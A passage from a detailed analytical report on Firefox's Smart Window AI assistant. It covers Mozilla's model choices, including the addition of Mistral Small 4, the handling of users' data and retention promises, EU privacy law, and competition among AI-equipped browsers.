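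The documented claim is only that Mistral Small 4 supports French and German among many other languages, and that Mistral is working on regional ones. Some press coverage described the regional work as finished. Rudra (2026), in *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI*, wrote that Mistral "has tuned the model directly on regional languages and dialects".

### How Mozilla evaluates models

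Mozilla does not rely on public benchmarks alone. In Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window*, a help page from May 2026, it describes four things that it considers before offering a model:

- **Browser tasks.** Firefox engineers test how well the model summarises web pages, answers questions about them and compares products.
- **Safety.** Mozilla checks how the model handles sensitive and harmful content.
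- **Comparison with the other models.** Mozilla looks for a characteristic that sets each model apart, and uses it as a label in the menu. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, gave shorter answers and wrote them faster than the others.
- **Cost.** Mozilla considers what the model costs to host and run, because this affects how many requests it can allow each user per day.

This method is sensible because testing a model on real browser tasks can reveal errors that a general benchmark misses, such as confusing the prices of two pairs of sneakers. The help page predates Mistral's arrival and doesn't mention language. In September, Mozilla added multilingual performance to its stated reasons.

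Neither the page nor the September announcement includes scores. The page also has no pass marks or weighting, so readers can't tell how much quality Mozilla would give up for a lower cost.

### What a browsing assistant needs

People usually ask a browser assistant for something they could do themselves in a minute or two, so an answer that takes a minute saves them little time. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Mistral Small 4 took 14.5 seconds to begin its answers with reasoning on and 1.6 seconds with it off. At those speeds, the user would wait about 44 seconds over the three passes of the sneaker request with reasoning and five seconds without, plus the time Firefox needs to load the pages. A pass that only selects a tool may well be quicker, but the difference would still be obvious.

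Mozilla therefore probably runs the model without reasoning for at least some requests. If so, the lower test results are the relevant ones, including 18.4% for tool use. The reasoning setting may then affect Smart Window's quality as much as the choice of model does.

Tool calls also have to be reliable, because an early mistake can carry through to the answer. If the model searches the history for the wrong week, it can end up comparing the wrong shoes. Some of the rules in Mozilla's March instructions read like responses to mistakes it had seen in testing. The model must not announce a search and then fail to run it. When a user answers "yes" or "sure", the model must check its own last question to see what the user has agreed to. Each suggested follow-up must have fewer than eight words and sit between special symbols, so that Firefox can turn it into a button.

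A model can fail at such details and still do well in mathematics, or the reverse. Smart Window's tools in April were few and mostly simple, so a model that struggles with the long conversations in τ²-Bench may still be good enough at choosing between an open tab and the browsing history. Mozilla can also adapt its instructions to a model's weaknesses, as it seems to have done with Qwen's refusals, and adjust the model's settings. It set Qwen's temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 1.0. Mistral recommends no more than 0.7 for its model.

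Summaries have to be faithful to the page, because someone who asks for one often won't read the original and so is unlikely to notice an invented detail. AA-LCR tests this only indirectly, because its questions require the model to draw conclusions from very long documents, and most web pages are short. Mozilla's own tests of page summaries would be the best evidence.

In March, VentureBeat summarized Mistral's case for the model as shorter outputs, which mean less waiting and lower costs. Short answers also fit a narrow sidebar. In this respect, Mistral Small 4 suits Smart Window better than gpt-oss-120b, which, according to Rudra, it replaced in the menu.

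The independent evidence suggests that Mozilla gave up some skill at using tools and following instructions in return for speed, brevity and fewer false statements. That can be a good trade in a browser if the model's tool calls prove reliable in Mozilla's own tests. Adding Mistral gave Smart Window a French supplier, but Google's model was already faster, and nothing published shows that Mistral's is better in French than the three models Smart Window already had.

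## How much choice of model do users have?

Smart Window offers three ready-made models, and users can also connect a custom model. Adding Mistral Small 4 did not increase the number of ready-made models. It almost certainly replaced OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

### The three models since May

| | Fast | Flexible | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) |
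| From Firefox 152 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) |
| After the Mistral deal (probable) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | Mistral Small 4 |

The last row relies on Rudra, who reported two days after the announcement that Mozilla had put Mistral's model in the "Personalized" category, "replacing OpenAI's offering". He also wrote that the other models were still available, by which he must have meant Google's and Alibaba's. Linuxiac counted three models on 24 September, and Mozilla's product page advertises "three models or bring your own". If there were also three before Mistral arrived, its model must have replaced one of them, and OpenAI's is the only one reported missing.

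The menu of models is probably the same in the United States, Canada and France. Mozilla's *Update "Model choices in Smart Window" sumo article for Fx155*, a staff request to revise the help page about models, includes a question about regional differences. The answer is only that Smart Window would also open in France. Firefox's code from March also has no country-specific rules for selecting a model.

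The request also shows that Mozilla had settled on Mistral more than five weeks before the announcement. A contributor had translated the new help text into French by 10 August, and the text was due to appear with Firefox 155 on 1 September. Some users may therefore have had Mistral's model before 16 September, although OMG! Ubuntu's list from the French launch still included OpenAI's.

People who had chosen OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b presumably lost access to it. Firefox saves the choice of model as a number. In Mozilla's test code from April, 1 stands for Google's model, 2 for Alibaba's, 3 for OpenAI's and 0 for a custom model. For each chat, Firefox looks up the model that Mozilla currently assigns to the saved number. If Mozilla reassigned number 3 to Mistral Small 4, Firefox automatically switched users who had picked OpenAI's model to Mistral's. If Mozilla retired the number, Firefox would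 have switched them to its fallback model, which was Qwen in April.

Mozilla's developers intended the lookup to work this way. One wrote in *use remotely provided model name and owners when showing model choices*, a task in Mozilla's public bug tracker, that Firefox should follow a remote change of model even if the settings screen still showed the old name. This is convenient when Google releases a better version of the same model. A change of supplier matters more, because some people choose a model for the company behind it. Mozilla may have notified the affected users, but its announcement doesn't mention them.

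### Labels and model names

Firefox asks users to pick a model the first time they open Smart Window. They can change it later, as often as they like, under "AI controls" in the settings. The labels describe how the assistant behaves: "Fast: Answers quickly", "Flexible: Solid fit for most needs" and "Personalized: Most tailored answers".

In the March test version, the first screen showed only the labels, and OMG! Ubuntu found the models' names in the settings. Mozilla then made the names easier to find. For Firefox 151, it rewrote the settings to give both the model and its maker, as in "Model gpt-oss-120B by OpenAI", according to Mozilla's *Update Settings > Assistant model strings*. Its developers also prepared names and makers for the first screen. The labels can still distract users from this information. The reviewer at It's FOSS chose the third option, called "Personal" on some screens,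 without noticing that it ran on an OpenAI model, and had to go into the settings afterwards.

Most people know nothing about "Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507", so a plain description is more useful to them than the name. But the labels "Fast", "Flexible" and "Personalized" leave out language, which Mozilla gave as an important reason for choosing Mistral, so they don't help a French user find the model that writes the best French.

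The third label also predates the Mistral partnership. Mozilla gave it to gpt-oss-120b because that model used Memories in its answers more often than the others. Mistral Small 4 may do the same, but Mozilla has not published a comparison that shows this.

### "No defaults you didn't choose"

Mozilla promises on its product page that Smart Window has "no defaults you didn't choose". This is largely true of the chat itself. Firefox asks users to choose a model at the start, and in Mozilla's settings code from April, no option is selected until they do.

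Firefox does have a default in a technical sense. Among the records that hold its instructions for each model, one chat record carries the mark "is_default". In the March code, Firefox selects a record in this order:

1. It discards records that don't suit the installed version of Firefox.
2. It looks for a model that the user has specified by name, which is possible through an advanced setting.
3. It looks for the model with the number the user chose at first use or in the settings.
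4. If it finds neither, it uses the record marked as the default.

The mark therefore identifies the fallback model for people whose choice is missing or no longer exists. Qwen had the mark in Mozilla's configuration file from about April. If Firefox can't get a suitable record, it uses a list built into the browser, which in March also named Qwen for chat. Mozilla's programmers call the models on that list "Mozilla's recommended models". On the May help page, Mozilla likewise advised anyone without a preference to choose "Flexible", which was Qwen.

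In the spring, Mozilla recommended Alibaba's model to undecided users. In September it wrote of recommending Mistral, but did not explain what form the recommendation takes. Mozilla could mark Mistral Small 4 as the default without releasing a new version of Firefox, but that would affect few people as long as everyone has to choose a model at the start. Changing the advice for undecided users, or the order of the options, would probably affect more, since people tend to accept what a product suggests.

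Mozilla's promise of choice is weaker outside the chat. Smart Window also uses models to name conversations, suggest questions and create Memories, but in the March code the user's menu choice didn't affect these tasks. The built-in list assigned Qwen to write titles, suggest questions and decide whether a message needed Memories. It assigned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to create Memories, remove duplicates and filter out sensitive subjects. Someone who chose OpenAI's model for chats was therefore also using Qwen and Gemini.

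If Mozilla has kept this arrangement, people who choose Mistral send their questions to a French company's model, while a Google model reads their browsing activity to create Memories. Mozilla may have changed which model handles each task since March, but users can't tell because the menu doesn't show this.

It's FOSS found that Mozilla had also pre-ticked the boxes on the setup screens for learning from chats and from browsing. Mozilla's promise appears under the heading "Pick the model that fits", so it probably wasn't meant to cover Memories, but a reader could easily take it more broadly.

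In early test builds, Firefox saved the user's choice of chat model but then ignored it, according to Mozilla's *Integrate modelChoice into smart/ai window model selection logic*. Mozilla fixed this in Firefox 149, before the wider beta began.

### Connecting a custom model

A custom model can run on a company's servers or on the user's own computer. Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* gives instructions for both.

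Mozilla's example of a remote model provider is OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models through one account. The user creates an account, generates an API key (a code that works like a password for software) and picks a model. They then select "Custom: Use your own LLM" in the Smart Window settings and enter the model's name, its endpoint (the web address that receives requests) and the key. OpenRouter has some free models and charges for others.

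To use a local model, the user installs a program such as Ollama or Lemonade Server, downloads a model, and enters its name and a local address, without needing a key. Mozilla's example models have three or four billion parameters and are small enough to run on many ordinary computers. Mistral Small 4 is far too large for most ordinary computers.

Firefox accepts an endpoint only if the connection is encrypted or the model is on the same computer. Someone who runs a model on a second computer at home has to set up encryption first. This is a reasonable precaution, since prompts can contain the text of private pages.

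Mozilla warns in the settings that with a custom model, Smart Window "may not work as expected". There are several likely reasons:

- **Tool calls.** The model has to request browser functions in the right form, and many small models do this poorly. A model that can't do it at all can still chat, but it can't search the history or open the five sneaker pages.
- **Space.** Mozilla's instructions for Lemonade Server set the context window to 8,192 tokens. The sneaker pages alone need about 12,500, and Mozilla's own instructions to the model take up part of the space.
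- **Instructions.** In the March code, Firefox looks for instructions that match the custom model. Unless Mozilla has prepared some, it uses those of the default model. In April these were Qwen's, which include an order to tell anyone who asks that the assistant runs on Qwen. A custom model that obeyed would misidentify itself.

Users who want a single supplier for all of Smart Window's language-model tasks can get one only by using a custom model instead of one from Mozilla's menu. In the March code, Firefox sends all of these tasks, including titles, suggestions and Memories, to the custom endpoint.

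Firefox also sends the prompts straight to the address the user entered, bypassing the Mozilla proxy. With a remote service, the user depends on that company's privacy terms, and the proxy no longer hides their IP address. With a local model, the prompt stays on the computer, though a web search still sends the query over the internet.

People can also use this route to get back a model that Mozilla has removed, such as gpt-oss-120b, which any hosting company can offer because its weights are open. Someone who wants a different Mistral model would have to connect it this way too.

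### Conditions of use

Unlike an ordinary Firefox window, Smart Window requires a Mozilla account. Users must also be at least 18, according to Mozilla's *Smart Window Terms of Use* (2026). Both conditions still apply to people who use a custom model, even one that runs entirely on their own computer. People outside the three beta countries can only join a waiting list.

Mozilla limits daily chats because it pays to host and run the models. In May, it described the allowance as "generous but reasonable" without giving a number on its models page. A user who reaches the limit can keep browsing in Smart Window but can't chat until the next reset. Mozilla doesn't pay for inference on requests to a custom endpoint, so the limit presumably doesn't apply to them, but its instructions don't make this clear.

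Users can't adjust the ready-made models, except through their Memories. For example, they can't change Mistral Small 4's reasoning setting, so Mozilla decides whether they get quick answers or more careful ones.

Mozilla reserves the right to remove any of the models at any time, and to withdraw a person's access or end Smart Window. In its terms, Mozilla promises notice if it changes the limits, withdraws access or ends the feature, but its help page about models includes no such promise about removing one.

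### Three models or a "multitude"?

In its announcement of the partnership, Mozilla wrote that users in every market could "still choose from a multitude of other AI models". The menu contains two others, so the claim is accurate only if it includes custom models. Mozilla recommends those for more advanced users and does not promise that they will work properly.

Firefox as a whole offers somewhat more choice than Smart Window. Mozilla's *AI on your terms*, published two weeks before the announcement, lists four chatbots for the separate sidebar: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat. But choosing Claude in the sidebar doesn't make it available in Smart Window.

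There are good reasons to keep the menu short. Mozilla tests each model and writes separate instructions for it, and repeats some of that work whenever Firefox gains a new function. Three options with simple labels are also easier to understand than a list of thirty technical names.

Mozilla was already using a Mistral model in Firefox a year before the two companies announced their partnership. Mozilla's *Under the hood* explains that it chose an earlier Mistral-Small model for Shake to Summarize, a feature released in September 2025 that summarises web pages, because of the model's speed, low price, open weights and good summaries. Mozilla later drew on that experience when it selected several models for Smart Window.

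The work of testing explains why Mozilla doesn't offer dozens of models, but not why it couldn't offer four. Mozilla had already tested gpt-oss-120b and written instructions for it, so keeping it would have taken less work than adding Mistral did. Mozilla has not said why it removed the model. It may have done so because few people used it, because it was slow or to keep the menu at three.

The replacement gave the menu its first European model, but it did not make the menu more open, since gpt-oss-120b has open weights too.

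## What happens to users' data?

Choosing Mistral Small 4 over another model changes which company reads a user's prompts. The rules on data should stay the same, because Mozilla wrote in May that every ready-made model in Smart Window follows Mozilla's privacy standards.

The rules on users' data appear in several documents, which don't all have the same authority. To turn on Smart Window, people have to accept Mozilla's terms of use and the Smart Window Privacy Notice, which prevail over the general Firefox documents if they conflict. Mozilla's help pages, its product page and the announcements of 16 September also contain promises, but users don't have to accept these texts, and the companies can rewrite them more freely.

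### What each party receives and keeps

| Party | What it receives | What it keeps | Where the promise appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's computer | Chats, browsing history and Memories | All three, until the user deletes them; Memories also expire | Privacy notice and help pages |
| Mozilla | Whole prompts, activity used to create Memories, account details and technical data | No chats without permission and no activity after creating Memories; other data for varying periods | Privacy notices |
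| The model provider, such as Mistral | The whole prompt, sent from Mozilla's IP address | Nothing after the reply | Help page and Mistral's announcement |
| Exa | A search query without identifiers that link it to the user | Nothing | Announcements of August 2026 |
| The user's ordinary search engine | Searches, sometimes reworded using Memories or chats | Whatever its own policy allows | The search engine's privacy notice |

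In the Smart Window Privacy Notice, Mozilla commits to forwarding only the information needed for the task and to hiding the user's IP address. The notice does not limit how long a provider such as Mistral may keep the prompt. A limit appears on the help page about models and in Mistral's announcement, but not in Mozilla's announcement.

The *Firefox Privacy Notice*, which applies alongside the Smart Window notice, partly fills the gap. In it, Mozilla states that its contracts require partners to handle personal data according to its instructions. Consumer law in the United States and the EU also forbids companies to mislead customers, so a false statement on a help page could have consequences. Still, users would have a stronger case for holding Mozilla to zero retention if the promise were in the notice.

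Mozilla is more definite about its own conduct. It promises never to retain chat logs without permission, and not to keep browsing activity after turning it into Memories. It is less clear about other data. Mozilla writes on its product page that it processes "limited technical information" to keep Smart Window running reliably, while the table in the notice lists eight categories of data for maintaining and improving the feature, including location, unique identifiers, browsing data and content. Some of these probably apply only when a user agrees to share a chat, but the table doesn't match each category to a legal basis. Mozilla's general rule for Firefox is to keep personal data for no more than 25 months, and interaction data, such as click counts, for 90 days.

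### Promises that users can't check

Mozilla's *Data Collection*, a guide for people who work on Firefox, sets a stricter standard. It classifies any feature that connects to a Mozilla server as data collection, even if Mozilla keeps nothing. The aim is to let people verify Firefox's privacy "without relying on retention commitments".

Smart Window falls short of that aim because its users have to rely on retention commitments from Mozilla, the model provider and Exa. They can check Firefox's public code to see what data leaves the computer, but they can't verify that the companies delete it. By the developers' definition, the phrase "No data collection by default" on Mozilla's safety page is also wrong. The text beneath it promises only that Mozilla won't collect conversations for training or human review unless the user opts in.

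Firefox protects some address bar queries more strongly than Smart Window chats. When people in the United States type in the address bar, Firefox can fetch suggestions from Mozilla through OHTTP, which sends an encrypted request through a separate proxy. The proxy sees the user's IP address but can't read the query, which Mozilla receives without the address. In Smart Window, Mozilla's server handles both the address and the query. It can probably recognise the account as well, since Mozilla's code for Smart Window requests an account token that covers the user's profile ID. Mozilla needs to tell users apart to apply a daily chat limit.

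The proxy therefore hides users from Mistral but not from Mozilla, which has an email address for every account.

### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention, Mistral promises not to store or log requests and replies for longer than it needs to produce the reply, according to *Zero data retention*, its guide for business customers. Customers have to ask for this and give a reason, and Mistral can refuse. Otherwise, Mistral keeps requests and replies for 30 days to monitor abuse, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2025). Open Terms Archive's *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days* (2024) dates this practice to May 2024.

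The option applies only to "stateless" services, which don't need to store anything between requests. This includes ordinary chat requests but excludes Mistral's agents, stored conversations, uploaded files and preview models. Smart Window seems well suited to it, because Firefox runs the tools and saves the chat itself, and needs only replies from the model. But Firefox has to resend the earlier part of a conversation with each new question, so even a provider that keeps nothing receives the whole exchange at once.

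The 12 March version of Mistral's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) sets out the company's standard terms for business customers' personal data. Mistral normally acts as a processor, handling the data on the customer's instructions, but it reserves the right to use the data for some purposes of its own, including automated moderation. Zero retention turns off abuse monitoring on Mistral's API, but the addendum still seems to allow other automated checks while a request is being processed.

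Legal orders are another exception. Mistral follows the customer's instructions unless the law requires otherwise, in which case it must tell the customer if legally allowed. Zero retention gives some protection, since a company can't hand over text it no longer has. When a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs in 2025, OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero retention, because it stored nothing of theirs. A court could still order a company to start recording.

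The commitment also covers only requests and replies. Mistral's general policy allows it to keep technical data about connections for a year, though that policy doesn't govern data it processes for businesses. Still, any online service needs some security logs. For Smart Window, these would show Mozilla's server connecting, the time of each request and perhaps its size.

Mozilla and Mistral have not published their contract, so it may follow these standard terms, improve on them or add exceptions. Zed's *AI Privacy*, for example, says that the code editor's model providers must accept zero retention, except for certain models whose requests the providers keep for safety reasons. If another company hosts Mistral Small 4 for Mozilla, that company's terms matter more than Mistral's.

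Mozilla may have the right to check how Mistral handles users' data. Under the standard terms, a customer can first ask for documents and, if these aren't enough, send an independent auditor once a year, at the customer's own expense and with 90 days' notice. The findings are Mistral's confidential information, so users might never learn them.

Mistral has separate settings for data retention and training, and the September announcement mentions only retention. The omission is a small concern because Mistral's policy rules out training on requests to its paid API, and a company can't later train on text it has deleted.

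### Web searches

Mozilla and Exa say in Fast Company Middle East's *Mozilla is bringing AI to Firefox—but only if you want it* that neither company retains the assistant's web search queries. Exa (2026) repeats the promise for itself in *Exa is now powering search in Firefox*, and Mozilla's *Firefox and Exa* refers to a "zero-data-retention commitment".

Firefox users depend on that commitment because Exa's *Privacy Policy* ordinarily allows the company to use queries to improve its services and does not treat them as personal data. Exa offers zero data retention only on its Growth and Enterprise plans, according to its documentation. Bryk (2025), in *Zero Data Retention across Exa Search Products*, defines the term to mean that neither the search company nor its subcontractors may ever store a query.

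Exa also tells people not to put personal information in their queries. A Smart Window user can't follow that advice, because the model writes the query. Mozilla's promise to leave out identifiers presumably covers things like account numbers, but not a name or address that the model copies from the conversation.

An ordinary search can reveal more, because the assistant may reword it using Memories or earlier chats. The search engine's own privacy notice applies to the query once it is sent. An interest that Firefox inferred and stored on the device could therefore reach Google, along with the IP address and cookies that Google uses to recognise the user.

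### Can the model provider identify a user?

Mozilla writes on its safety page that the AI service doesn't see the user's IP address or a unique identifier for the browser or computer, and that it "cannot directly identify you or your location". The claims about technical identifiers are plausible, but the broader claim that the service can't directly identify users or their location is too strong.

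When a user asks about a place, the prompt may include their city, region and country, so the provider can learn their approximate location without an IP address.

A prompt can also contain details that identify the user. Someone who asks the assistant to shorten an email may include the signature, and a question about a late parcel may include an order page with a name, street address and telephone number. The proxy would have to remove these details to keep them from the model, and Mozilla does not describe such a step.

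Less obvious details can also identify people. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million search queries with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters at *The New York Times* identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Language models have since made this kind of inference easy. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer attributes such as location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Inferring attributes is easier than finding a name, but a few accurate attributes can leave very few candidates.

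Browsing data is also distinctive. In *Why We Still Can't Browse in Peace* (2020), Mozilla researchers Bird, Segall and Lopatka studied two weeks of browsing by about 52,000 Firefox users and found that 99% of the distinct browsing profiles were each unique to one person. They could recognise about half of the people who had visited at least 50 different sites by comparing one period with another.

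Memories condense that sort of information into a few lines. Mozilla's help page gives examples such as following WNBA (US women's basketball) standings, using Python and C++ tutorials, and planning trips to Austin. Each could describe many thousands of people, but far fewer would match all three, especially if the prompt also included their city.

These studies used datasets covering many people or long periods. A provider that deletes each prompt after replying can't assemble such a dataset. Hiding the IP address prevents the easiest kind of identification, and users depend on zero retention to prevent other kinds.

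Mozilla's list of service providers is hard to reconcile with its claims about identifiers. In the version dated 15 December 2025, Mozilla already named Mistral as a provider of "AI-based features" and said that Mistral processes contact data, interaction data, technical data and unique identifiers. Mozilla defines contact data as details such as an email address or telephone number, neither of which a model needs in order to answer a question.

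The entry probably refers to Shake to Summarize, the older Firefox feature that used a Mistral model, and may have been written carelessly. It omits content, though a model can't summarise a page without receiving its text. The list is also a poor guide to Smart Window's other suppliers. It includes Google but not Alibaba, OpenAI or Exa, and Mozilla warns that it is incomplete. An entry explaining what Mistral receives from Smart Window would give users firmer evidence than a general assurance about the proxy.

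### Less noticed terms

Firefox pauses updating Memories while Smart Window is closed, but can use the browsing from that period once the user reopens it. If learning from browsing is on, someone who returns to Smart Window after a few weeks in Classic windows may therefore send Mozilla several weeks of activity.

An early reviewer at OMG! Ubuntu found Memories based on activity from months before they had switched the feature on, and called this the "creepiest aspect of Smart Window". XLE reposted the passage in *I was reading a review of Firefox's experimental Smart Window feature*. Beep's post on another forum, *Firefox's beta feature "Smart Window" shared browsing and search history*, also shared the review and drew 178 comments.

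According to the reviewer, Mozilla admitted a mistake and said it would limit Memories to activity after the user opts in. According to Mozilla's help page from May, Firefox can still start with up to 60 days of browsing history. The controls Mozilla added to the setup screens also fall short of what it promised.

Firefox includes relevant Memories in prompts, which go to Mozilla and the model provider. The help page is therefore also too reassuring when it says that Mozilla stores Memories on the device "so only you can see them".

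In the notice, Mozilla mentions only its own server as the place where it creates Memories. If it still uses a Google model for this, as in the March code, the browsing activity also goes to Google, because Mozilla can't run that model itself without the weights, which aren't public. The zero-retention promise presumably covers that data too.

Firefox automatically saves chats on the user's computer, not on Mozilla's servers. Other people who use the same Firefox profile can presumably read them. Deleting chats or browsing history does not delete the Memories drawn from them.

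Mozilla may also run temporary experiments that process additional data, including location and browsing data. It promises to notify users if an experiment would materially change how it handles information, but not to ask separately for their consent.

Under the terms of use, users grant Mozilla a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide license" to use and share whatever they enter, but only as far as necessary to answer them. The license doesn't allow Mozilla to sell the text or train a model on it. A more practical risk is that users must guarantee they have permission to provide the material. An employee who asks for a summary of a client's confidential document makes that guarantee personally.

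### What EU law requires

Since the launch in France, Smart Window has had to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation defines personal data as information about a person who can be identified "directly or indirectly", so a prompt could still be personal data even if, as Mozilla claims, a provider can't "directly" identify the user. A company also needs a lawful basis for each use of personal data. Mozilla relies on contract, consent and legitimate interest.

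The contract basis covers processing the company needs to do to provide the service. Sending a question to a model clearly qualifies. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court held that the processing must be objectively indispensable, so making a service more convenient or personal is rarely enough. Mozilla seems to accept this, since it bases personalisation on legitimate interest instead.

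Consent has to be informed, specific and freely given through a clear action, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The same court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent. If French users see the pre-ticked boxes for Memories that It's FOSS found in the North American beta, leaving them ticked is not consent.

Mozilla cites consent as its legal basis for Memories only when users ask Smart Window to remember something or deliberately give it information. Since the assistant can't create a Memory on request, in practice Mozilla must be relying on legitimate interest for almost all Memories.

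To rely on this basis, a company must have a genuine interest and show that the processing is necessary for it. It must also weigh that interest against users' rights and reasonable expectations, and let users object. Mozilla has a respectable case because Smart Window is optional, Mozilla says it deletes the activity after processing, and users can switch Memories off. Necessity is harder to show. Smart Window already runs small models on the user's computer, and a regulator might ask why those models can't create Memories too. Mozilla could answer that they aren't good enough or that many computers are too slow, but its notice doesn't discuss this.

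Sensitive data is probably the weakest point. Under the GDPR, companies usually need explicit consent to use information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, and legitimate interest isn't sufficient. In the Meta case, the court found that visits to certain websites can reveal such information. Mozilla's filter for sensitive Memories may not solve the problem, because in the March code it ran on Google's model, so at least some sensitive information could leave the device before the filter removed it.

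French users can ask Mozilla for a copy of their data, object to some uses of it, or complain to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. Even if they choose a French model, Mozilla, an American company, receives their prompts before Mistral does.

### Chrome, Edge and the Firefox sidebar

On its product page, Mozilla contrasts Smart Window with "most AI assistants", implying that these keep transcripts, train on conversations or sell data. The claims about transcripts and training fit its two largest rivals, at least under their 2025 consumer terms. Google saved conversations with Gemini, the assistant in Chrome, for 18 months by default and could use them to improve its models. Human reviewers read some of them, and Google could keep those for up to three years, even if the user deleted the originals. Microsoft also stored conversations with Copilot, the assistant in Edge, for 18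 months by default, and in many countries it trained models on them unless users opted out.

Smart Window's stated terms are clearly better on both points. Its disadvantage is that it involves more companies. Google makes both Chrome and Gemini, while a single Smart Window request can involve Mozilla, Mistral and Exa, each with its own promise to delete the data.

People who want Mistral can also use Le Chat in the Firefox sidebar, where the privacy trade-off is different. Mozilla has no access to those conversations, but Mistral stores them until the user deletes them. It can also train on conversations from ordinary consumers who haven't opted out. Mistral doesn't offer zero retention in Le Chat on any subscription, according to its *Can I activate Zero Data Retention (ZDR)?*. In Smart Window, Mistral promises to keep nothing, but every prompt to its model goes through Mozilla.

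## Is AI competition moving to the browser?

AI companies used to compete mainly over who had the best model. When Mozilla announced the partnership, it argued that they now also compete over "which models people can access, through which products". It fears that a few companies with closed models will control the browser, the search engine and the model together, leaving other developers with no way to reach people. Its answer is a browser that works with several model suppliers, so that "Mistral can reach Firefox users without owning the browser".

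Mozilla has historical reasons for this worry. The Mozilla project began in 1998 at Netscape, when Microsoft was driving Netscape's browser out of the market by building Internet Explorer into Windows. Netscape's share fell from over 70% to under 1% within a few years, according to Vasquez Duque's *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (2025).

Mozilla's argument depends on four premises: that models are becoming interchangeable for everyday tasks, that the browser is a main route to AI, that browser owners favour their own models, and that people rarely switch.

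### Are models interchangeable?

For simple tasks, the models are largely interchangeable. Any model in Smart Window's menu can probably summarise a news article well enough for most readers, and Mozilla seems to have replaced OpenAI's model with Mistral's under the same label.

Research on search engines also suggests that people put up with some loss of quality. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) paid Google users to switch to Microsoft's Bing for two weeks and reversed the order of Bing's unpaid results for some of them. These users rated Bing lower, but its share of use fell by only 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The true effect could be as large as 9 points, so the experiment doesn't show that quality is unimportant.

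The models differ more on harder tasks. On Artificial Analysis's test of tool use, for example, Mistral Small 4 did much worse than the OpenAI model it replaced. An assistant that enters the wrong order number in a returns form also causes more trouble than one that writes a weak summary. As browser assistants handle more of these tasks, differences in quality should matter more, which favours the companies with the strongest models.

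If models were interchangeable, Mistral could compete more easily with larger developers, but Mozilla could also replace Mistral as easily as it replaced OpenAI. Users would gain little from a choice between such models. Mozilla's argument works best if models are similar enough for a smaller developer to compete but still differ in ways people care about, such as the quality of their French or the country they come from.

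### Is the browser a main route to AI?

Hundreds of millions of people use AI without a browser assistant. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (PPC Land, "Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says", October 2026).

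Neither total separates people who used a phone app from people who used a website. Someone who opens ChatGPT's website in Chrome reaches AI through a browser, but Google doesn't decide which model that person uses. Phones also limit the browser's importance, because more than half of human web traffic comes from mobile devices, where people can open an AI app directly.

The browser matters more when the assistant needs something only the browser has, such as the user's open tabs, history or signed-in accounts. AI companies want that access. An OpenAI executive testified in April 2025 that the company would be interested in buying Chrome if a court forced Google to sell it. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, offered $34.5 billion for Chrome that August. Both companies also built their own browsers.

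Mozilla is therefore right that the browser has become a place where AI companies compete. It is probably not yet the main one.

### What does each browser build in?

Google has by far the strongest position. The table shows the main AI features in each browser alongside Cloudflare's traffic figures for July to September 2026, as compiled in TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) and *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026).

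| Browser | Share of all traffic | Share of desktop traffic | Built-in AI | Main source of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 68.60% | 67.88% | Gemini | Google |
| Safari | 17.77% | About 7% | Apple Intelligence | Apple, with Google as a partner |
| Edge | 6.93% | 15.63% | Copilot | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Firefox | 3.65% | 7.40% | Smart Window (optional) | Google, Alibaba and Mistral, or the user's own choice |

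(Safari's desktop figure covers four weeks in June and July.)

These percentages are shares of browser requests that Cloudflare classifies as human, not shares of people. Firefox had 6.11% of desktop page views in September 2026 and Chrome had 65.09%, according to StatCounter, which counts views on websites that carry its tracking code.

Cloudflare's figures show Firefox's desktop share falling from 8.04% to 7.40% in a year, while StatCounter's show it rising from 4.45% a year earlier, a figure reported in ITdaily's *Google Chrome Dominates Global Browser Market with 72 Percent* (2025). Firefox's share also varies widely by country in Cloudflare's data, and is almost 12% of traffic in Germany, one of the next two countries where Mistral says Smart Window will launch.

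In 2025, OpenAI released a browser called ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity released one called Comet. Their market share is hard to measure because both use Chromium, the open-source code on which Google builds Chrome. Cloudflare relies on each browser to identify itself, and its *Browser Market Share Report for 2025 Q4* has no category for either, so it may count some of their traffic as Chrome's.

Google and OpenAI favour their own models. Google built Gemini into Chrome, and OpenAI built Atlas around ChatGPT. The other companies fit Mozilla's premise less well. Microsoft has relied heavily on OpenAI's models for Copilot. Apple announced in January 2026 that its next generation of models would build on Google's Gemini. Perplexity has let paying subscribers choose between models from several companies.

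A developer can therefore reach a large browser's users without owning the browser, which is what Mozilla wants for Mistral. But Apple and Microsoft choose their suppliers, and they have chosen two of the largest AI companies. It is more accurate to say that browser owners promote their own assistants and decide which models those assistants use.

Brave, another independent browser maker, worked with Mistral before Mozilla did. In January 2024, it made Mistral's Mixtral the default model in its assistant, Leo. More than two and a half years later, Mistral still sold mainly to businesses.

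### Why people stay with a default

Allcott and colleagues' experiment gives the best evidence on why people seldom switch search engines. The researchers recruited 2,354 desktop users in the United States, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google, and gave different groups different reasons to reconsider their choice.

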